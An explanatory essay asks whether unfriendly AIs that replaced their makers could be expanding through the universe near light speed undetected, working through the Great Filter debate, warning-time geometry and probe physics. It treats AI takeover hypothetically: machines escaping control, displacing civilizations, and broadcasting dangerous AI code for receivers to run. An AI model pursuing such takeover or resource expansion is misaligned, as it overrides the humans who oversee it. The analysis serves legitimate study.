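# Could AI be expanding through the universe at near light speed without our seeing it?

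## Why would an AI that replaced its makers be visible, and what is the near-light-speed reply?

The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between the seemingly enormous number of chances for life in the universe and the absence of any confirmed sign of technological life beyond Earth. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The absence itself, whether or not it is puzzling, is called the *Fermi silence*. Astronomers have been looking for such signs for more than sixty years. Organic molecules have turned out to be common in space, as have planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water. Yet the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that there is still no undisputed sign of another civilization, despite excitement over Tabby's star, whose light dips irregularly, and ʻOumuamua,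 an object that crossed the solar system from interstellar space in 2017.

Perhaps we see no alien civilizations because they tend to build AI systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them and disappear. The usual objection is that we could then look for the machines instead, and nobody has found those either. One reply is that such machines might spread through space at almost the speed of light, in which case hardly anyone would see them coming.

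### The Great Filter and the past light cone

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that because space near us looks dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to life that lasts and expands. He called whatever makes that chance so low the *Great Filter*. It may be more than one obstacle. Candidates include the need for the right kind of star system, the emergence of self-copying molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals with big brains, and whatever might stop a civilization like ours from leaving home. Hanson argued that the standard accounts of biologists, astronomers, physicists and social scientists together imply a much weaker filter than the one we observe, so at least one of those accounts must be wrong.

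Twelve years later, Hanson (2010) put a number on this in *Beware future filters*. We can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilization. A star's chance of producing one is the product of the chances of passing each step, p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. With no success in more than 10^20 tries, p is presumably below about 10^-20, which is twenty factors of ten. Hanson measures shares of the filter on this logarithmic scale, so a tenth of the filter is two factors of ten. If even that much still lies ahead of us, our own chance of starting a wave of colonization is below 1 in 100.

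That is why people care where the filter is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Where are they*, distinguishes a filter behind us, some extremely improbable step that our ancestors happened to take, from one still to come in the next decades or millennia. A filter still to come would have to stop nearly every civilization. Asteroid strikes are poor candidates because some civilizations would escape them. A technology that every civilization discovers, and that nearly always destroys its discoverers, would fit much better, and superhuman AI looks like it could be one.

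Telescopes show the past, so we see a star 80,000 light-years away as it was 80,000 years ago. If an AI at that star began to spread 50,000 years ago, no telescope on Earth could show it for another 30,000 years. Our *past light cone* is the set of all places and times from which light could have reached us by now. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, an event that happened t years ago at a distance of d light-years lies inside the cone if d ≤ t. The Fermi silence is evidence only about our past light cone, so it is compatible with an AI having already consumed the far side of the galaxy.

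But the delay alone doesn't explain why we see no such AI. Light from anywhere within a hundred million light-years is at most a hundred million years old, and many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. An AI that set out a billion years ago from any star in that volume would have had plenty of time to become visible.

### The visibility objection

An AI is *expansionary* if it spreads from its home system and converts the matter and energy it reaches to its own use. This behavior is usually expected because more matter and energy help with almost any goal. Even an AI with modest aims at home might send out probes to make sure that nothing interferes with it. Its expansion could be easy to see. If it surrounded a star with energy collectors (a "Dyson swarm"), the star would look dimmer in visible light, and the collectors' waste heat would glow in the infrared. As the AI did this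 to more stars, the altered patch of sky would grow.

From there the objection runs as follows:

1. If AI is the Great Filter, then many civilizations have reached roughly our stage within our past light cone, and AI has replaced nearly all of them.
2. At least some reasonable share of those AIs would be expansionary.
3. An expansionary AI changes its surroundings on a scale that we could see from very far away.
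4. We see nothing of the kind.
5. Therefore AI is not the Great Filter.

The argument needs only a small fraction of AIs to expand, because a late filter implies a very large number of human-stage civilizations (civilizations at about our level that arose in untouched space). Suppose there were a million whose light has had time to reach us. If AI replaced 99 in every 100, and only one in a hundred of those AIs spread, there would still be 9,900 expanding AIs for us to see, and we have found none.

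Hanson argued on his blog that we must take seriously some future disaster that would stop us from making visible use of the resources around us. He added in a parenthesis that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." He gave no further argument there.

Katja Grace (2010), in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Grace asks which existential risks could account for any part of the filter and rules out two classes. Some disasters are too big, because if one had destroyed everyone in the observable universe at once, we wouldn't be here. Others are "not the end", because they destroy humans, or much of what humans value, but still allow space colonization. These include a lasting totalitarian state and superintelligent AI, which would presumably be better at colonizing the stars than we are.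 Knowing that a large filter exists therefore gives no extra reason to fear AI, although it may give extra reason to fear disasters that do end expansion.

Hanson's remark is about observation and fails if something keeps a spreading AI out of sight. Grace's argument is closer to a point about definitions. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) describes the filter as whatever keeps dead matter from becoming a civilization "big and visible on astronomical scales". By that definition, an AI that fills a galaxy has passed through the filter, even if its makers died. Near-light-speed expansion alone doesn't change this, but the argument depends largely on whether "filter" means whatever keeps the sky empty or whatever ends civilizations like ours.

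By the end of 2010, the objection was also being used as a reason to worry less about AI. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* was a post on the discussion site LessWrong addressed to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI-safety organization. It pointed to the absence of "paper-clippers", AIs that turn everything within reach into some worthless product such as paper clips, and tentatively concluded from this that unfriendly AI could not be the most dangerous existential risk.

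That goes too far, as the fullest early treatment of the subject helps to show. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), a 2012 LessWrong post, starts from Hanson's parenthesis and argues that believing the filter lies ahead conflicts with believing AI is the main danger. If the filter lies ahead, many civilizations must have reached our stage. If AI usually ended them, the sky should contain many spreading AIs. It seems to contain none, so something else must usually end them. Someone confident that AI is the main danger should instead conclude that few civilizations ever reach our stage, which puts most of the filter behind us. A 2014 LessWrong post states the dilemma in its title, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*.

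The second way out allows AI to be as dangerous as anyone feared. The 2012 post grants that a planet might have a one-in-a-googol chance (1 in 10^100) of producing intelligent life, which might then have a one-in-ten chance of surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. Such a universe would be silent, and most of its few inhabitants would lose to their machines. The silence is therefore much weaker evidence about what AI will do here than about whether AI explains the missing aliens. According to one commenter in the thread, people at the Singularity Institute had always held that unfriendly AI makes the Great Filter more puzzling, and had never offered it as the explanation.

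According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), anyone who follows discussion of AI will run into the claim that Dyson swarms and near-light-speed spacecraft would arrive within a few years of AI taking over AI research. One of its examples is the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects such spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents gets to work. Such forecasts can be used to support both the argument that other civilizations' AIs ought to have built Dyson swarms where we could see them and the reply that near-light-speed travel may have left us very little chance to see anything.

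### The near-light-speed reply

The 2012 post contains the seed of the reply in a parenthesis of its own. We should expect to see other civilizations' AIs spreading, it runs, or else to see nothing at all, because they would have wiped us out. A commenter in the same thread took up that second possibility and asked what would follow if civilizations expanded at the speed of light once they had superhuman AI. (Another commenter answered that they had raised the idea in earlier discussions, so this is an early statement and probably not the first.)

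According to the comment, we are unlikely to see the makers before their AI takes over. Judging by our own case, a civilization may develop superhuman AI less than 200 years after it becomes detectable from other stars. Two civilizations would rarely detect each other during so short a phase, even after correcting for the travel time of light.

Anyone who can ask where the aliens are must live on a world that no AI has dismantled. In the comment's terms, we must be outside the "expansion cone" of every such civilization. Let the *front* be the moving outer boundary of the region an AI has taken over, and let v be its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Our *past expansion cone* is the set of all places and times from which a front could have reached us by now. An AI that set out t years ago from d light-years away lies inside this cone if d ≤ vt, and inside our past light cone if d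 ≤ t. We can see it and still be here only if vt < d ≤ t, a range that shrinks toward zero as v approaches 1.

The commenter's example was a tiny self-replicating seed launched at 99.9% of the speed of light, with a laser sending the instructions after it. The commenter did not know how the seed would slow down at the other end. At 99.9% of the speed of light, a front would finish crossing our galaxy's 100,000 light-years only about 100 years after the light from its launch, compared with 900,000 years after at a tenth of the speed of light.

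Faster expansion is easier to observe only up to a point. A front moving at one metre per second would need more than a billion years to reach even the nearest star, and nobody would notice it from a distance. Somewhat faster fronts would spread far enough to be conspicuous, but slowly enough that observers could see them long before they arrived. At almost the speed of light, observers would have almost no time to see the front before it reached them.

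Set out in full, the reply has four premises:

1. The front of an expansionary AI moves at almost the speed of light.
2. Anyone in its path therefore sees it only shortly before it arrives.
3. Where it has arrived, observers like us are gone or never evolve. (*Displacement* covers both cases.)
4. Such AI is rare enough that no front has reached us yet.

If all four hold, we should expect an empty sky even if AIs are expanding elsewhere now. The reply would also weaken the basis for Hanson's figure of 10^20, which counts every quiet star as a failure and so assumes that we would have noticed a success.

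The comment does not assume that expanding AIs are rare. Its author thought that every civilization might survive the arrival of AI and expand, and that we would still see nothing, because we could only exist in the last region nobody had used up. That argument depends entirely on our having to be somewhere untouched, which other commenters immediately disputed. It also doesn't explain why an untouched region would still exist this late, when so many stars formed before ours. Assuming that expanding AIs are rare fixes this but limits the reply. It can explain why we don't see some expanding AIs, but the more there are, the harder it is to explain why none has reached us.

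The premise that an expanding AI would displace us is uncertain. One participant in the 2012 thread mentioned, without endorsing, the possibility that an older civilization's AI already controls our region and lets species develop as far as we have, on condition that they never colonize galaxies. Such an AI could surround us without removing us, and the speed of its expansion would not be why we see no sign of it.

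The reply also doesn't cover AI that stays at home. As another commenter pointed out, we would see no sign of an AI whose goals required no resources beyond its own solar system. It might, for instance, only stimulate its own reward signal. If nearly all AIs were like that, AI could be the Great Filter, and the visibility objection would fail because it wrongly assumes that AI expands, whatever speed physics allows.

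The premise of short warning depends on how long an expanding AI's wave would be visible before it arrived, which varies with the wave's distance and speed. The premise of near-light speed depends on whether an AI could launch, protect and stop its probes at such speeds. We can test the rarity premise by asking how many expanding AIs could exist without our seeing one. Humanity's date of arrival in cosmic history also matters here, since common expanders would leave little untouched space for latecomers. The displacement premise raises the question of whether our not having been displaced counts as evidence or is merely a condition of our being able to ask. What we can infer about fast waves from an empty sky depends on the premises of speed and short warning together, because an empty sky fits both fast waves and no waves at all. Even if all four premises survive, we still need to settle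 whether an expanding AI that we rarely see could be the Great Filter, and how much of the visibility objection would be left.

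## How long would one wave be visible before it arrived?

Suppose an expansionary AI sets out from a star D light-years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe for now. Light from the launch reaches us after D years. The front, moving at speed v, takes D/v years. The warning time is the difference:

warning = D/v − D = D × (1/v − 1) years

The factor 1/v − 1 is 1 at half the speed of light, but only about 0.01 at 99% of it.

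| AI sets out from | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 | v = 0.99 | v = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the nearest star (4.25 light-years) | 4.25 years | 6 months | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| 100,000 light-years (the width of our galaxy) | 100,000 years | 11,100 years | 1,010 years | 100 years |
| the Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light-years) | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 billion light-years | 1 billion years | 110 million years | 10 million years | 1 million years |

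These warnings are short compared with the age of the universe, but most are very long by human standards. People have pointed telescopes at the sky for a little over 400 years. A front that started a billion light-years away and moved at 0.99 times the speed of light would be visible for about 25,000 times as long. It would have to move at more than 0.9999996 times the speed of light to cut the warning to 400 years.

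By the time the first light arrives, however, a front moving at a fraction v of light speed has already covered that fraction of the distance. The physicist S. Jay Olson works through the consequences in several papers. In one of them, *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017), a young civilization sees another one begin to expand 3 billion light-years away. If the front moves at 0.9 of light speed, it has come 2.7 billion light-years by then.

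If the AI spends P years building things we could see before it launches anything, we get P more years of warning. This matters most for fast fronts that start nearby. At 0.999 of light speed, a thousand years of visible construction on the far side of our galaxy would raise the warning from 100 years to 1,100. The same construction a billion light-years away would barely change the warning, and one dimmed star at that distance would be far too faint to notice.

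A delay between the probes' arrival and the first visible change shortens the warning. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) separates a thin front of probes, which nobody can see from afar, from the visible engineering that follows a time T later. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life* (Olson, 2015) sets T at 10 million years, which Olson considers ample for colonizing a galaxy. If the front started a billion light-years away and moved at 0.99 times the speed of light, that delay would use up nearly all the warning before the probes reached us. We would regain that time only if they also took 10 million years to convert our own galaxy and left us alone in the meantime.

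### The visible shell

The shorter the warning, the less likely we are to be living during it. If an AI starts a billion light-years away and expands at 99% of the speed of light, we can see it today only if it set out between 1 billion and 1.01 billion years ago. If it was equally likely to set out at any time in the last 5 billion years, there is about an 80% chance that its front has already passed us, a 20% chance that its first light is still on the way, and a 0.2% chance that we can see it.

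That example fixes the distance. A more general measure is the share of places from which someone could see the wave. After t years, light from the launch has filled a sphere with a radius of t light-years, and the front has filled a smaller sphere with a radius of vt. The *visible shell* is the region between them, which the light has reached and the front has not. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the shell's share of the volume that the light has reached is

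(t³ − (vt)³) / t³ = 1 − v³

Of the volume that light from the launch has reached, the share the wave has not yet reached depends only on the wave's speed, so it is the same a thousand years after launch as a billion years after. The share is 88% at 0.5c, 27% at 0.9c, 3% at 0.99c and 0.3% at 0.999c. It falls below half at about 0.79c.

This is why hardly anyone could be seeing the wave even though it gives millions of years of warning. A billion years after a launch at 0.99 times the speed of light, the shell where the wave is visible but hasn't yet arrived is 10 million light-years thick, and its inhabitants have plenty of time to study the wave. But the front has already taken the other 97% of the volume that the light has reached.

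Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gets the same factor by starting from the observer. At any past moment, our past light cone is a sphere, and our past expansion cone is a smaller sphere inside it with v times the radius. No expander can have started in the smaller sphere, since we are still here, so any we can see must have started in the remaining 1 − v³ of the larger sphere's volume. This fraction is the same at every past moment, so it applies to our whole past light cone even if the rate at which expanders appear has changed over time. The number of waves we should expect to see is therefore proportional to 1 − v³, though it also depends on how many expanders there are.

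For a front moving at v = 0.9 of light speed, the share is 1 − v³, or 0.27. A slower front makes our past expansion cone narrower, but the cone goes back just as far in time, so its volume is proportional to v³. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Annihilating aliens & Rare Earth suggest early filter* instead gave 0.35, roughly 1 − v⁴, reasoning that a light cone's volume grows with the fourth power of its age because it has three dimensions of space and one of time.

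The fourth power does belong in the post's own calculation, which concerns civilizations that are visible for a period τ and then expand at almost the speed of light. The cone that must be empty then has the same shape as our past light cone, but is shorter by τ in time and narrower in space. If civilizations have been arising at a steady rate for t years, the share of the light cone in which we could see one during its visible phase is 1 − (1 − τ/t)⁴, or about 4τ/t when τ is small. With t at 10 billion years, a visible phase of a million years gives 0.04%, and one of 200 years gives less than one in ten million. Even that is too high if the civilization resembles ours, since, as another commenter pointed out, telescopes like ours could pick up signals like ours from only a few light-years away. We would be more likely to see a Dyson swarm that stood for centuries before the expansion began.

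The factor 1 − v³ is also an upper limit because it counts every place the light has reached, whether or not anyone there would notice anything odd. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand with a much weaker signature than people usually assume, in which case seeing no front would be weaker evidence that there is none in our past light cone. Olson grants in a footnote to the 2018 paper that expanders might hide, or might spread without yet using resources visibly.

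### What a fast front would look like

If the front changes the galaxies it passes enough for us to tell, its near edge would appear to move faster than light. After s years of expansion at a fraction v of light speed, the part coming straight at us is v × s light-years closer, so its light reaches us only (1 − v) × s years after the light from the launch. We would see the edge cover v × s light-years in (1 − v) × s years, an apparent speed of v/(1 − v) times the speed of light. At v = 0.99, that is 99 times the speed of light, although nothing has travelled faster than light. The far edge would appear to recede at v/(1 + v) times the speed of light, which is always less than half the speed of light.

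Although the AI spreads equally in all directions, the region we see would therefore look lopsided, stretched toward us. At 90% of light speed, it would extend 19 times as far on the near side of the starting point as on the far side. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) works out the shape using geometry that astrophysicists have applied since the 1960s to explosions that expand at close to light speed.

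We would be looking at that long shape end-on, as a round patch of sky. Olson's expression for the patch's size simplifies to

φ = arccos(v) − arccos(vt/D)

where φ is the angle from the center of the patch to its rim and t is the number of years since launch. The patch starts as a point when the first light arrives (t = D). When the front arrives (vt = D), the second term is zero and φ has grown to arccos(v). A very slow front would fill half the sky by then. A fast one covers much less, because light from its outlying parts has not reached us yet.

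| Speed v | Apparent speed of the near edge | Width of the patch on arrival | Share of the sky on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the speed of light | 120° | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 times the speed of light | 52° | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 16° | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 999 times | 5° | 0.05% |

Even the last of these is about ten times as wide as the full Moon. A front moving at 0.99 times the speed of light would look as wide as the Moon after only 6% of the warning time, and ten times as wide halfway through.

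The patch would still grow too slowly to be a dramatic sight. If the front had started a billion light-years away, the patch would take some 600,000 years to look as wide as the Moon. Early on, it would widen by about an arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree) in 400 years. Astronomers would have to recognize it by the odd appearance of the galaxies inside it. Olson does not commit to what those galaxies would look like. Dyson swarms are one possibility, but an AI with a better source of energy than starlight might leave the stars alone.

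In every scenario where Olson expects us to see any expanders, the nearest one typically covers between 0.1% and 10% of the sky (1% is about 2,000 full Moons). The searches that Olson reviews had examined nearby galaxies one at a time. Olson suggests looking much deeper into space at small spots scattered across the sky, since a patch that large would be hard to miss entirely. So if light from a wave that far away has reached us, we are unlikely to miss it because it covers too little of the sky.

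### What the expansion of the universe changes

In an expanding universe, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that the front of an expanding civilization would not slow down in this way. They compare it to a plane, whose engines set its speed relative to the surrounding air. At each stop, the civilization builds new probes from local material and launches them at full speed. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, says that the trips between galaxies take so much longer than the stops that the front moves almost as fast as the probes.

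If the front does keep its speed, 1 − v³ stays the same, because the expansion of space stretches the paths of the light and the front by the same factor. Expansion adds less than 5% to any warning time in the first table, if we use today's distances and suppose that the first light arrives now.

At longer distances, a front can be visible without ever arriving. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, light that leaves today can only reach galaxies that are now within about 16.7 billion light-years, according to Olson's 2017 paper. A front that leaves today at 0.9 times the speed of light can only reach those within 15 billion. Anyone between those distances will eventually see the AI, but it will never reach them. Similarly, a front that we discovered now would never reach us if it had started 8 billion light-years away (measured as the distance today) and moved at 0.3 times the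 speed of light. Olson considers 8 billion light-years about the farthest we could plausibly see one, because light from farther away left before there had been time for advanced life to evolve.

Expansion also makes the delay T more important. Space keeps expanding while the probes work, so the visible changes are spread over more distance than the probes crossed. The visible front therefore moves faster than the probes did. If T is long enough, the front moves faster than its own light, and the first sign of the AI is the transformation of one's own neighborhood. No signal travels faster than light, since the probes delivered the instructions at less than that speed. Olson calculated in the 2014 paper that when the universe was 7.5 billion years old, this would have required probes moving at about 0.95 times the speed of light and a delay of half a billion years.

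In the 2018 paper, Olson treats the delay as negligible because even 100 million years would change the visible front's speed by less than 1%. That is reasonable at half the speed of light, but at 0.99 of light speed the front is only 1% slower than its light. At today's rate of expansion, a 100-million-year delay would raise the visible front's speed from 0.99 to about 0.997 of light speed, cutting the warning time by two thirds. With the same delay, probes faster than about 0.993 of light speed would give no warning.

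### At the speed of light and beyond

A front moving at exactly the speed of light has no visible shell, so the only warning would come from whatever its makers did before launch. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, no civilization expanding at that speed is visible to another when the other arises. Probes can't travel that fast because they have mass. The same paper mentions one exotic alternative, in which a civilization triggers the decay of the vacuum and a bubble that destroys everything spreads at light speed. Another possibility came up in the discussion of *Annihilating aliens & Rare Earth suggest early filter*. Expanders could broadcast the code of a dangerous AI ahead of their ships, hoping that someone would receive it and run it. The code could arrive with the first light, but it would only work on listeners who had computers and were unwise enough to run it.

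The 2023 LessWrong post *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* goes further and imagines an AI that expands faster than light. No one would see it coming, because it would arrive before any light from its launch. The post responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that a superintelligence could travel faster than light, partly because of the Fermi paradox. Its author replies that such an AI would take over the whole universe so quickly that there would be almost no later observers. Any observer should therefore expect to belong to the first civilization, or close to it, and to see nothing in the sky. The author calls this very speculative and lists several holes, the first being that faster-than-light travel is probably impossible.

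There is no evidence that faster-than-light travel is possible. The best-known idea is the warp drive that physicist Miguel Alcubierre described in 1994, in which a bubble of distorted space carries its contents along. The equations of general relativity allow it, but *The Warp Drive* (2025) names its need for negative energy density as one of the main obstacles. Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, tested four such designs and found that the bubble wall in all four violates the null energy condition, which is roughly the requirement that a ray of light never meets negative energy. This does not prove that every design would fail. The general theorems against faster-than-light travel rest on assumptions that some physicists dispute, and Le lists a few proposals that fall outside them. But nobody has shown how to make or gather the matter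 that a working drive would need.

Faster-than-light travel would also add little to the near-light-speed reply. At 0.999 of the speed of light, the visible shell is already only 0.3% of the volume that the light has reached. Going faster than light would remove that shell, but it would make our existence harder to explain, since an AI that started far outside our past light cone could then have displaced us.

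## Could an AI expand at almost light speed?

Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second, or 0.006% of the speed of light. Reaching the nearest star in 50 years would require 8.5% of light speed, which Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, considers well beyond our present capabilities. We therefore have no experience relevant to expansion at 90% or 99% of light speed. The case that it is possible consists of calculations about what a far more capable builder could do within known physics.

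### A plan for reaching every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how a civilization could use the resources of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within its reach. They assumed that engineers would eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that machines would be able to do any task without people. A superhuman AI would presumably meet both conditions.

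The probe has to deliver a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from local rock. They give it a mass of 30 grams. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can grow into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, so they don't think 30 grams is unreasonable. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also treats large self-replicating probes as feasible, even within humanity's immediate capacities.

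The energy comes from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, launch material into orbit, turn it into collectors and use the extra power to mine faster. They would take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four, if a third of the collected energy is usable, a tenth of that goes into lifting material, half the planet is suitable and each batch takes five years to process.

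Coilguns, which push a projectile along a line of electromagnets, then launch the probes at an assumed 50% efficiency. A rocket would have to carry its own fuel, so the plan uses rockets only for stopping.

| How the probe stops | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
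| Fusion rocket | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 0.99 | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The six hours of the title therefore belong to the fusion probes at 0.8 of light speed, which need 1.37 × 10^30 joules in all. The arithmetic holds up, apart from two misprints that don't affect the totals. (The paper prints the 1 kg probe's kinetic energy ten times too high, and gives one distance in megaparsecs that should be in gigaparsecs.)

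The last row doesn't support the near-light-speed reply. Those probes are meant for the most distant galaxies, and they can do without a rocket only because the expansion of the universe slows them down throughout the trip.

The plan has a large margin in energy, since the swarm could supply a million times what it needs in about 700 years. The margin in mass is smaller. A fusion rocket needs about 450 tonnes at launch for each kilogram it brings to rest from 0.8 of light speed, and the plan assumes that the probe uses up its own engine as propellant until only the 30-gram replicator is left. If the smallest workable fusion engine weighed a tonne, the probe would weigh 450,000 tonnes at launch. Sandberg told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, that with the 500-tonne replicator, a fusion reactor 45% less efficient would make the full launch take a billion years.

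### The cost of the last few percent

A probe of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where the Lorentz factor γ = 1/√(1 − v²) grows without limit as the speed v, in units of c, approaches 1. The table extends Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket calculation to higher speeds, again for a 30-gram replicator. The last column gives the power that interstellar gas delivers to the front of the probe, calculated with a formula from *Space races* (Sandberg 2018).

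| v | γ | Kinetic energy ÷ mc² | Mass with antimatter rocket | Mass with fusion rocket | Heating by gas, per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 24 kW |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.29 | 0.4 kg | 1,150 tonnes | 72 kW |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 6.09 | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 1.2 MW |
| 0.999 | 22.4 | 21.4 | 24 kg | 10^15 tonnes | 13 MW |

A probe travelling at 0.999 of light speed needs 17 times as much energy per kilogram as one at 0.9, and its trip is a tenth shorter. The swarm could still supply enough energy for one fusion-braked probe at 0.99 of light speed in about three hours. Building and launching that probe would be harder, because it would weigh over a billion tonnes.

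Armstrong and Sandberg say little about how the launcher would work. A gun that accelerated its load at a million times Earth's gravity would need a barrel 6 million kilometres long to reach 0.8 of light speed. To reach 0.99, it would need one 56 million kilometres long, nearly the distance from the Sun to Mercury. A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that particle accelerators already reach a Lorentz factor of 7,500, far above the 22 needed for 0.999 of light speed. But they accelerate single particles, which have far more charge for their mass than a machine would.

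A laser pushing a reflective sail needs no barrel, but its push weakens as the sail speeds up because the light reaches the sail with a longer wavelength and less energy. Shen and Li (2026), in *Relativistic Lightsail Propulsion Dynamics*, find that most of the gain in speed comes early in the acceleration. For a perfect mirror, the force from a given beam is multiplied by (1 − v)/(1 + v), where v is the sail's speed as a fraction of light speed. This leaves 5% of the original force at 0.9 of light speed and 0.5% at 0.99.

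A probe is harder to stop than to launch because there is no launcher at its destination. Stopping from 0.99 of light speed with rockets alone would in practice require antimatter. The probe could instead brake against gas at its destination with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field deflects charged particles. Sandberg cites a calculation in which such a sail slows a probe from 0.99 of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. Bailer-Jones notes that these sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, so they would suit only heavy craft. That rules out the 5 kg probe but not the 15-tonne one. Using a magnetic sail to remove most of a heavy probe's speed and a fusion rocket to remove the rest seems to me too promising to dismiss, though nobody has designed such a probe in detail.

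### Gas and dust

At these speeds, thin interstellar gas hits the front of the probe as a beam of particles. In *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022) describe how the particles stop inside the shield and emit X-rays, which add to the dose that the electronics must survive.

The gas hardly slows the probe, but it does heat it. Gangwar (2026) shows in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* that the heating grows roughly with γ², but goes too far in concluding that no passive material could survive it. In the paper's example, a sphere 10 metres in radius absorbs 36 megawatts at 0.99 of light speed, but the paper's own formula gives that figure for 0.9 and about 460 megawatts for 0.99. A surface at about 2,250 kelvin would radiate even that much away, and tungsten stays solid at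 that temperature.

The maximum speed also depends heavily on shape. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, or 0.997 of light speed. A metre-long needle with a front of one square centimetre could reach a γ of 96, or 0.99995 of light speed. Radiation damage may set a lower limit than heat. Sandberg expects both to become a problem for anything made of molecules "at a few γ's", or somewhere above 0.94 of light speed, although a thick shield or a magnetic deflector might raise that limit.

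Much less is known about dust. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates that a small probe at 0.2 of light speed would hit a grain every 3.2 seconds, with each impact delivering about 0.04 joules. The same grain would deliver about 12 joules at 0.99 of light speed and 40 at 0.999. According to Bailer-Jones, nobody has done dust experiments even at 0.05 to 0.1 of light speed.

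*The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) modelled a trip to Alpha Centauri and found that gas would damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres, while dust grains would blast craters in the surface. Graphite would resist the gas better because it conducts the energy away. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) notes that this work covers speeds of about 0.05 to 0.5 of light speed. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) reported that there was no theory of how grains collide with solid targets at higher speeds. It suggested a shield of ice that the craft keeps refreezing as dust wears it away.

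Armstrong and Sandberg would avoid the problem by sending spare probes. They assume that each probe has a cross-section of one square centimetre and survives any impact weaker than a grenade blast. At 0.99 of light speed, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit harder than that. The number of probes needed for one to get through grows exponentially with distance, reaching about 31 for the farthest galaxies, which they round up to 40. At 0.999 of light speed, the same assumptions would require more than 10,000 probes for each of those galaxies. Within a billion light-years, two or three probes would be enough at either speed.

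So dust between galaxies looks manageable. Inside galaxies it can be a few million times denser, and Sandberg told Muehlhauser that an unshielded probe would probably get only about 1,000 parsecs (3,300 light-years). An informal analysis, unpublished at the time, led Sandberg to think that shields built with atomic precision could solve this. Probes might also avoid the worst of the dust by flying above the plane of the galaxy.

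### From probe speed to front speed

A front made of many hops is slower than its probes. If each hop covers d light-years at speed v and each stop lasts s years, then

front speed = v / (1 + vs/d)

As Olson argues, the stops hardly matter between galaxies. Sandberg allows about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use. On a hop of a million light-years, a 40-year stop slows the front by 0.004%, and a 10,000-year stop slows it by 1%. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves the stops out.

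Detours between galaxies matter more. Using a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, Olson found that the shortest route to a galaxy, with jumps of up to 60 million light-years, was on average 1.1% longer than a straight line. That is negligible for a front moving at half the speed of light. But probes following such routes at 0.999 of light speed would produce a front moving at only 0.988 of light speed, and the warning would be about 12 times as long as the probes' own speed implies. A front at 0.999 would need direct flights over much longer distances, like those in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

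Inside one galaxy, the argument depends on the length of the hops. The table assumes probes at 0.999 of light speed.

| Length of each hop | Front speed with 1-year stops | Front speed with 40-year stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 100 light-years | 0.989 | 0.71 |
| 3,300 light-years | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| 1 million light-years | 0.999 | 0.999 |

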